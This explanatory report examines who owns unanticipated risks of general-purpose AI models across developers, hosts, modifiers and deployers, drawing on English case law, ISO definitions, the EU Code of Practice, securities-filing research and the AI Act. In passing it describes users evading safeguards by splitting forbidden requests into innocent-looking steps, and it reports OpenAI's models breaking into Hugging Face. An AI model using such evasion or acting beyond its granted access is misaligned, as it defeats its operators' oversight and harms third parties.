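# Who Owns a Risk Nobody Anticipated in General-Purpose AI Models

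## What owning a risk means, and how a model changes after release

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, and that other companies can build into their own products. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Most businesses therefore adapt a model that another company has already trained. This creates a value chain in which one company develops the model, others host, modify and use it, and the people it affects may have dealt with none of them.

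A general-purpose AI model sometimes shows an ability, or a way of going wrong, that nobody had listed as a risk when it was released. Asking who "owns" that risk can mean asking who has to deal with it, who may have to answer to a regulator or a court, or who ends up paying. These are often different companies.

### The parties

In an invented example, a model company trains a general-purpose model. A cloud host runs the model on its servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send text to the model and receive its replies. A software firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of data, here several years of repair requests from blocks of flats. A landlord with thousands of flats uses the fine-tuned model to read tenants' messages, decide which are urgent and book engineers. The model treats a tenant's second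 message about a boiler as a repeat of the first and closes it. A friend staying in the flat suffers carbon monoxide poisoning.

In this case, the model company is the model provider, the software firm is a downstream modifier and the landlord is a deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle, here the software firm, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the system. The Act also has its own rule on who counts as a provider. Reed and colleagues' term for someone in the friend's position is "recipient", a person who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

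Their main point about the chain is that knowledge is divided along it. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less skilled, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm happens. Users know best what depends on the system, but may not know about faults that someone further up the chain has already found. In the boiler case, the model company may well know that its model tends to merge similar messages, while the landlord knows that a second complaint about the same boiler is a worse sign than the first. No one has both facts, which together amount to a warning.

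### Four senses of ownership

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The definition comes from ISO 31073, a vocabulary that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). Because an owner needs both accountability and authority, neither the landlord's housing manager nor an engineer at the model company owns the risk. The manager is accountable for boilers but has no authority over the model, while the engineer could retrain the model but has never heard of the landlord.

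A party can have a legal duty without the means to perform it well. The landlord has to keep its flats safe whether or not it can inspect the model. Liability comes later, when a court orders someone to pay for a harm, and even a party that took every reasonable care can be liable. Who finally bears the loss is settled later still, after insurers have paid, contracts have shifted the bill and perhaps one of the companies has gone bankrupt.

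Under English law, an organisation may be liable for a fault that only another company can fix. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the statement's example of a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The Taskforce considers that the trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to protect patients. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Only the developer can fix the tool, but the trust owes the duty and would face the patient in court, and it would bear the whole loss if the developer had no money left.

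The software firm in the boiler case is also in an awkward position. The Taskforce thinks a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model, so negligence claims are more likely to fall on the firms that build and deploy applications. A&O Shearman calls these firms a "squeezed middle". The software firm can try to disclaim liability to the landlord, but if the landlord refuses and the model company will not share the cost, the firm bears the remaining cost itself.

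### Five ways a released model changes

All this is harder because other people keep changing what a model does after its developer has tested and released it. Even if the model never changed, the tests would be a poor guide. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a credit-scoring tool has one task to test against, while a general-purpose model has none, so testers measure broad abilities whose link to any real job is often tenuous.

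The easiest way to get new abilities from a released model is better prompting. Users find wordings that draw out abilities nobody had tried to use, while the model stays the same. Some of these wordings get around safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking steps. Anyone who can send the model a message can make this kind of change. Whoever runs the servers can see and record those messages, but picking out a new ability from millions of them is harder. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines, advises developers to keep extending their list of uses and misuses after release, based on what downstream users discover and on monitoring of API traffic. This advice assumes that the list will be incomplete at release.

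Added tools and software can matter more than any prompt. Developers use the term "scaffolding" for code around the model that lets it plan, remember, browse the web or act in other systems. Suppose the landlord's assistant could only suggest closing complaints last month, but can now close them itself. This creates a new danger even though the model has not changed. The software firm and the landlord control this change and can see it. The model company sees at most the requests that reach its model, and little or nothing of what happens in the landlord's repair system.

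Fine-tuning alters the model itself. As Wang and colleagues note, a firm can do it without knowing how the original developer built the model, and without the developer knowing that it is happening or why. It can also take little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The software firm controls the change because it chooses the data, but it will naturally test the result on repair requests and so see only some of the effects. Experimenters have found that fine-tuning on one narrow task can shift a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. If the tuned copy is on the cloud host's servers, the host could test it more widely, given a reason to.

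Developers continue to fine-tune their systems after release and connect them to databases of recent facts. When the model company updates its model, it controls the change and knows what it changed. The landlord may learn of the update only when the assistant starts to behave differently, and by then the assistant is running on a later version of the model than the one the software firm tested.

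The Taskforce suggests that an application developer who has released updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to punish diligence, but thinks the fear of breaching a duty by not updating will more than offset any disincentive to update. This is only partly reassuring, because a firm can breach a duty only if it has one, and a firm that never updates has a better argument that it has none.

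Finally, AI systems interact with one another. The landlord's assistant might exchange messages with a heating contractor's scheduling agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent replies that the fault is "already logged", and the assistant interprets this as "already dealt with". Both have behaved just as they did in testing, and each operator controls and sees only its own side of the exchange. Reed and colleagues observe that this kind of risk may not appear until the system is in use, and that AI agents can now recruit other AI systems as helpers, some of them untrustworthy. When that happens, the landlord may not even know which companies are involved.

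How much the model company can see or do about any of this depends on how it released the model. With API access, the model stays on servers run by the company or its cloud host, and whoever runs them can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. How much a cloud host monitors and reports to the model company depends on their contracts with each other and with the customer. With open weights, the company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. It cannot recall or monitor the copies, and users can remove safeguards more easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the resulting risks spread irreversibly and across borders.

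Once a model's weights are open, the developer cannot see how others prompt it, connect it to tools or fine-tune it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Downstream firms gain stability in exchange. A landlord with its own copy has a model that nobody else can change overnight, so last month's tests still apply. Opening the weights moves control from the developer to downstream users, who often know less about the model than the developer does.

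### What "nobody anticipated it" can mean

After the poisoning, every company in the chain might say that nobody anticipated it. That could mean any of four things: no one anywhere could have known, outsiders knew but the responsible party did not, the companies knew but none of them had the job of dealing with it, or someone knew and decided to accept the risk.

Sometimes no one could have known about a risk, as in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), a case in the English Court of Appeal. A workman accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten salt at 800 degrees Celsius. A minute or two later the bath erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years, and only experiments after the accident showed that the material breaks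 down above 500 degrees and causes a steam explosion. The court found that the employer neither knew nor ought to have known of the danger. It overturned the trial judge's award of £150, so Doughty bore the loss even though he was not at fault.

If another manufacturer had run those experiments ten years earlier, anyone who had read the results would have known about the danger, but Doughty's employer would not. The argument would then have been about whether the employer should have read them. Reed and colleagues think such gaps in knowledge are common in AI supply chains, where companies tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality.

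A risk can also lack an owner even when everyone knows about it. Suppose the model company warns in its documentation that the model merges similar messages. The software firm and the landlord both read the warning, but the firm assumes that the landlord's staff review closed complaints, and the landlord assumes that the firm has fixed the problem. A telephone call might have helped the friend in the flat, but more research into the model would not have.

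Some risks are known and accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If that happens, nobody can say it was unanticipated. ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and expects whoever accepts a risk to keep monitoring it. The definition does not address whether the people who would be harmed had any say in the decision.

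### Foreseeability

Courts deal with unanticipated harms by asking whether they were foreseeable, meaning whether a reasonable party in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. In US negligence law, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a defendant is liable only if the injury was a foreseeable result of its breach of duty, on the view that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for freak accidents. Because the standard is what a reasonable party would have expected, a company can't defend itself by showing that it never considered the harm. A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely, as the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000).

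Courts usually require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In the leading British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. Experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords still found the Post Office liable, because a boy who plays with a lamp may burn himself, and it made no difference that the lamp, "a known source of danger", had caused the burns in an unpredictable way.

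Nine months later, Doughty's lawyer tried to use this decision, arguing that everyone knew hot liquid could splash out of the bath and burn someone, and that the eruption was only a bigger splash. The judges disagreed and held that an eruption from a chemical change was a different kind of accident. The two courts may not have drawn the line in the same place, since both claimants were burned by a source of heat that everybody knew to be dangerous.

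The outcome depends a good deal on how broadly a court describes the harm. Any landlord could foresee that the assistant might fail to pass on an urgent message, but nobody could foresee that it would close a complaint because a contractor's agent had used the words "already logged". Abungu argues for the broad description, and says a developer should not escape liability just because the path from its system to the injury was novel, complex or obscure. By contrast, Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who has proposed that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable.

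In a passage that Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes, the UK Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". But it also doubts that a model developer could foresee a particular use of a model with such an enormous range of uses. If courts follow both lines of thought, the poisoning could be foreseeable for the landlord but not for the model company, and developers of more general models would be better protected.

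### Why a list of risks leaves some without an owner

Companies try to settle who owns each risk before anything goes wrong, commonly by keeping a list of risks with a name beside each one. The list comes from what ISO calls risk identification, the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", so a risk that nobody has described isn't on the list and has no named owner.

In the ISO vocabulary, residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has done what it can. It "can contain unidentified risk" and is also called "retained risk", so a company retains any risk it failed to notice. But accepting a particular risk takes an informed decision, which nobody can make about a risk they have not identified. The company therefore holds a risk that nobody in it chose to accept or has the authority to manage.

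The 2009 definition gave the risk owner authority to manage "a risk"; the current one has just "risk". ISO made the same edit in several neighbouring definitions, so it probably didn't intend to change the meaning, although the new wording could cover a person who looks after a whole field of risk, listed or not.

The vocabulary is also meant for the risks that an organisation faces, and it defines risk by its effect on objectives. Each company in the boiler case would list the threats to its own objectives, and a risk to the tenant's friend would be on that list only if the company considered the needs of people like the friend relevant to those objectives. A failure that arises between two companies can be missing from both lists, even when each list is complete by that company's standards.

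Barrett and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They include a procedure for responding to "a previously unknown risk when it is identified", which at least makes someone responsible for acting from then on. They also advise each organisation to take on the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. In the boiler case, the model company would then deal with how messages are merged, and the landlord with what a second complaint means. But each company has to judge for itself whether it knows more than the others, and it has little basis for doing so when suppliers don't share what they know.

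## The named risk owner inside a model company

Within a single company, a chief executive can make a colleague responsible for a risk, give them a budget and ask about it a month later. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits the developers of the most advanced models to making such arrangements before anything goes wrong. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for "systemic risk".

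Under the Code, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk of a model helping novices make a biological weapon would qualify, but the error in the boiler case, where a model merged two similar messages from a tenant, probably would not, because much weaker models can make the same mistake.

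### What signing commits a company to

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

Commitment 8 applies to only some of these companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would have models advanced enough.

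Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether they sign or not. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties in that chapter. The Commission wants the signatory to be someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. According to its guidance on submitting documents, developers that have not signed are expected to tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how they intend to comply.

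Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's own objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*.

Until August 2026 the AI Office had no power to enforce any of this against model providers. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company that cannot say who manages a systemic risk may now have to admit that to the AI Office.

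### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides the work into ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, and assurance.

The owners are senior executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to any serious incident, and delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. A head of product can usually delay a launch or remove a feature, so this arrangement comes close to ISO's idea of an owner with both authority and accountability. It also gives the risk to someone whose success probably depends on launches.

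That may be why a different executive has to support and monitor the owners' work and carry out risk assessments. This executive could be a chief risk officer, but can't also be responsible for research or product development. A board committee oversees the arrangement. Somebody such as the head of internal audit provides assurance, which means telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate.

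A company that follows this pattern is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1, but companies may divide the work differently to suit their structure. Small and medium-sized companies have a lighter version, in which one board member can handle oversight.

The Code doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model. The company must report to the AI Office how it reached the decision, but the Code doesn't explicitly give the monitoring executive power to stop a launch. If the head of product and the chief risk officer disagree, the outcome depends on the company's own rules.

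Measure 8.2 requires the company's management to ensure that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses the common problem of giving someone a title but no means to do the job. Computing power matters because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of it, and the safety team competes for the same machines as the researchers training the next model.

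Under Measure 8.3, companies must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include internal reporting channels that staff use, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. This culture could matter more than the organisation chart for a risk nobody has listed, because the first person to notice it may be a junior engineer with no formal responsibility for it.

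In October 2026 DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 "because the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, legal context and purpose, and takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. The analysis also compares the commitment's three measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a checklist for Measure 8.1.

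These methods of interpretation matter for risks that nobody has identified. Elsewhere, the Code requires companies to analyse "each identified systemic risk" and set criteria for accepting it, but Measure 8.1 is not limited to identified risks. It makes owners responsible for managing "systemic risks stemming from Signatories' models", so on the ordinary meaning of the words they already own the systemic risks they have not yet found. The measure's purpose supports the same reading, because an owner who answers only for listed risks has little reason to add to the list. Proportionality may support a narrower reading. It would be harsh to fault an executive for not managing a risk that no reasonable search would have revealed, although it would be fair to ask how hard the company had searched.

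### How companies record who is responsible

The Code requires each signatory with a model in this class to write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk, including how it allocates responsibility. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy, but has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could describe the allocation in terms of posts and committees, so even the AI Office may not find a person's name in the framework.

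*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), published by the research organisation METR for an imaginary developer, gives companies a format to follow. Its section on risk responsibility follows the three measures of Commitment 8. OpenAI has also publicly explained how its safety work corresponds to the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* just before enforcement began.

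Anthropic and OpenAI had made quite different arrangements before the Code existed. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided on releases together. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a committee of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, and a board committee oversaw it.

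Anthropic had a named officer for this kind of risk. Under Measure 8.1, a chief science officer could be a risk owner but would have difficulty qualifying as the independent monitor. At OpenAI, the expert advisory group made recommendations and top leadership made the decisions, so the group's role looks more like support and monitoring than ownership. Either company may have reassigned these responsibilities since.

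### From a first signal to an owner

Suppose thousands of pharmacies use AI agents to order medicines. Several software firms sell these agents, which all run on the same advanced model. When a delivery is late, every agent orders a little extra. The extra orders cause more late deliveries, and within weeks some patients cannot get their heart medication, a risk that nobody at the model company had anticipated.

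The company's first chance to catch the problem would have come before release. Under Measure 2.1, it compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which are systemic. Every company's list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A shortage of medicines is not among them, so someone would have had to think of it. There is a hint in the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk, which includes poor coordination between AI systems.

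Testing might also have caught it. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended tests designed to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but these tests are part of analysing a risk the company has already identified. Engineers testing whether a model can break into computer networks may well discover something surprising about networks, but they are unlikely to simulate a few thousand pharmacies.

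Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find faults and watching public forums. The company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. If it sells its own products that use the model, it must monitor the model in those too, but in this case the products belong to other firms. A medicines wholesaler who notices the strange orders might complain to one of those firms, or post about the orders on a trade forum that the model company doesn't read.

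Measure 1.2 requires the company to assess risks continuously, so if it does see the post, it can widen its assessment or repeat it in full. Under Measure 7.6, the grounds for a new assessment include a material change in how people use the model, or a near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The company must also update its report to the AI Office every six months for its most capable models, unless their capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. Here, the company could argue that only the pharmacies' use of the model has changed.

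In a full assessment, the company would return to Measure 2.1, add the shortage to the list and decide whether it is systemic. If it is, the risk goes to an executive, most likely the head of product, who can assign it to a manager. The company then has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm is and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must either reduce the risk or restrict or withdraw the model.

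The risk could stay unassigned at several points in this process, most importantly when the company decides whether it is systemic. Agents built on a weaker model might have over-ordered in the same way. If so, the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, and Commitment 8 does not require anyone to own it. The people who make this decision work for the company that would have to deal with the problem if they judged the risk systemic.

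The problem could also go unaddressed because two executives each think it belongs to the other. The head of research may regard over-ordering as a fault in the pharmacy software, while the head of product may regard it as a property of the model. Measure 8.1 makes each the owner of systemic risk in their own area, but a risk that arises from the interaction between the two areas could belong to either. The monitoring executive is the obvious person to notice that neither has taken it on, but would first need to know about the problem.

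With open weights, the monitoring may end too early. Under the Code, it lasts until the company retires the model and stops making it available. Downloaded copies keep working after that date, and so do the pharmacy agents that run on them.

### When somebody has been hurt

It is easier to establish who owns an incident than who owns a risk. If a patient dies for lack of medication, the company must send the AI Office a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must later add an analysis of the root cause, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines apply whether or not the risk was on the company's list, and the risk owners' duties explicitly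 include managing the response.

The deadlines are weak because they run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. Measure 9.1 requires the company to look at sources such as media and police reports, and to tell software firms, users and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents, but the Code does not oblige those firms to use them. The regulator may also learn of an incident late. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reports.

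In the boiler case, if the model is advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, its developer would have to report the carbon monoxide poisoning within 15 days of learning that the model played a part. Someone would also have to investigate and explain why the model closed the tenant's second complaint. But the Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has put the harm right, where possible, and dealt with any related systemic risks. Merging similar messages is probably not a systemic risk, so the company could explain the incident fully and close the file without anyone having to own the risk of another poisoning.

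### What companies tell their investors

Companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office and may publish only summaries, so outsiders have few ways of knowing which risks a company has recognised. One way is to read its US securities filings. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to publish their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings in *Whose Risks Count?* to find out whether companies had disclosed a type of AI risk before it caused harm.

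Researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident. Two language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into the same 24 types, and a human coder who checked samples of both agreed closely with the main model. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the incident's type of risk appeared in either.

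Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings mentioned that type of risk both before and after the incident. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

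In half of the 1,901 incidents, the type of risk appeared in neither the filing before the incident nor the one after. Companies disclosed it in both filings in 44.5 per cent of incidents, and only in the later one in about 5 per cent. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as false answers, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses, but only 2 per cent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power.

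Overall, the type of risk was missing from the filings for half of incidents, but that share fell rapidly, from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, it fell only from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

Companies write these filings for investors and may leave out risks they know about, so the filings can't show that companies failed to foresee half of the harm their AI systems did. A company may know that a change to its search engine could ruin a small newspaper, but not disclose this because the loss would fall on the newspaper. The company's size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly in part because a single injury to a warehouse worker makes no visible difference to the finances of so large a company. Outsiders can't tell whether a company was unaware of a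 risk it omitted or whether somebody there knew about it and accepted it.

The pattern fits this explanation. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop buying from the company, so the harm can cost the company money. Companies mention these risks in their filings far more often than social system harms. Disinformation harms the public at large but rarely gives any one person a claim. Allmendinger and colleagues studied what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot rule out that some companies failed to disclose risks that investors should have known about.

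Disclosing a risk also does not prove that a company foresaw it. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, which a lawyer could write without knowing of any particular danger. When a type of risk was already in the filings, companies left the passage unchanged after 45 per cent of incidents and revised it only in general terms after another 44 per cent. A warning that AI "may produce harmful content" does not identify who is responsible for preventing it.

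Companies that provided the AI system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents, compared with 24 per cent for companies that only deployed another company's system. Deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which might not cover the risk that a provider changes the model without telling them. The study excludes companies that were not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

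A company that follows the Code has to list possible systemic risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, whether or not the harm would ever cost the company money. Large-scale disinformation could therefore have an owner inside the company even if it is missing from the securities filings, provided that it passes the test for systemic risk. The harm to the ruined newspaper would probably fail that test, and it doesn't belong in the filings either.

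## A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act

The Code of Practice deals with responsibility inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm much further down the supply chain can also become the legally responsible provider of a general-purpose AI system by starting to use it for a sensitive task such as hiring, even if the firm doesn't change the system.

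Suppose a hotel group gets 4,000 applications for 60 front-desk jobs. It already pays for a general AI assistant, which a software vendor has built on another company's model. The group's IT team writes a small program that sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and fixed instructions, and gets back a ranked shortlist with a reason for each candidate. Months later, someone notices that the tool ranks CVs higher if applicants wrote them with help from the same model. People who wrote their own were less likely to get an interview. Nobody at the group had anticipated this risk.

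The tool resembles one in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, one of two papers that Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, published in June 2026 through the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the papers belong to. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content. Still, the papers make recommendations on how much help the Act should require AI suppliers to give their customers, and companies that supply AI have an obvious interest in that question.

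### How the hotel group becomes a provider

The Act sets its most demanding rules for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system.

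The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, according to the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act as it now stands, includes this definition. The vendor sells its assistant for writing emails and summarising documents, so it is not high-risk when sold.

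The hotel group then uses the assistant to rank applicants. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. This applies to the group even though it has not altered the assistant or the model inside it, because, as CERRE points out, the rule depends on the new purpose and not on a technical change. The vendor is no longer "a provider of that specific AI system", but it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else.

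The group probably could not rely on the exception in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely job performance comes close to the standard definition of profiling.

If the group had skipped the vendor and connected its program directly to the model, it would probably not need Article 25(1)(c) to become a provider. It would have developed an AI system of its own and put it into service, which is the ordinary definition. The duties would be the same, but no earlier provider of a system would owe it any help. (If the group also fine-tuned the model, a separate rule based on computing power would decide whether it became a provider of the model as well.)

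The vendor's marketing can change the result. If its brochure shows the assistant ranking CVs, hiring is arguably part of the vendor's intended purpose, which would make the vendor the high-risk provider and the hotel group a deployer. A vendor that advertises its assistant for "any business task" is harder to classify, because the definition of intended purpose does not settle whether it is enough for a phrase to include hiring without mentioning it.

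On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Arthur Cox, reports that the guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If the Commission also judges products described as broadly applicable by the purpose they actually serve, vague marketing would give a vendor little protection. The vendor would be safer naming the uses it does not intend.

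### What the group has to do

As a provider, the hotel group must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. It also needs suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the rankings. It must show that the tool is accurate enough, including for particular groups of applicants. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the requirements. It can do this assessment itself for hiring tools. Finally, it adds a CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

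The group is also the deployer, since it uses the tool. Under Article 26 it must assign oversight to competent people with real authority, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the authorities and stop using the tool.

The risk management process covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The tool's tendency to favor text written by its own model may not have been known or reasonably foreseeable when the hotel group did its assessment. The Act handles unforeseen risks mainly through post-market monitoring, which requires a provider to collect and review experience of the system in use and correct any problems it finds. The group therefore becomes responsible for a risk missing from its assessment once its monitoring detects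 it, and may be responsible earlier if a regulator thinks adequate monitoring would have detected it.

The group could easily test for this fault by submitting the same career history twice, once in the applicant's words and once rewritten by the model, and comparing the ranks. The test requires no access to the model's internals, but someone has to think of it, and the people most likely to do so work for the model company or the vendor.

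### What the vendor and the model company owe

The vendor has to help the group take over. Article 25(2) already required it to cooperate closely and provide the necessary information and any technical access the group could reasonably expect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), a package of amendments to the Act, spelled out what this includes. Where relevant, the vendor must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the group about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing.

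The duty to inform covers only known limitations, so the vendor has to tell the group about the fault if it knows about it, but not if it has never looked for it.

Article 25(4) sets out a second duty, which covers suppliers in general. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool or service used in it must specify in writing what information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. Firms that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they publish a general-purpose model.

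The reference to models is new. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that officials in the European Parliament provisionally agreed in March to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March, then replaced them in June with the text it had agreed with the Council, which represents national governments (European Parliament, 2026). Article 25(4) of the final text lists an "AI model" among the things a third party may supply, so the extension survived at least in part.

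The change may be smaller than it appears. The open-source exemption already excluded general-purpose models, and that exclusion would have been pointless if Article 25(4) had not covered them. Schnurr, writing before the final text, already read "components" as including models. The new list in Article 25(2) still binds only the earlier provider of an AI system, which here is the vendor and not the model company.

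It is less certain that the sanctions survived. Article 25 sets no penalties; those are in Article 99. In the 2024 version of the Act, Article 99's list of specific fines covered breaches of Article 16, which binds the hotel group, but not breaches of Article 25. The group could therefore be fined for inadequate documentation, while the supplier who had refused to provide the missing pages faced no fine under that list.

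The model company also has duties that do not depend on what the hotel group does. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the regulator and give downstream firms enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

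None of this is tailored to hiring. The documentation might mention that the model tends to prefer its own writing, but it will not explain how this affects a shortlist of hotel receptionists. Article 55 probably does not help either. As in the boiler case, weaker models could have the same fault, so it isn't a systemic risk.

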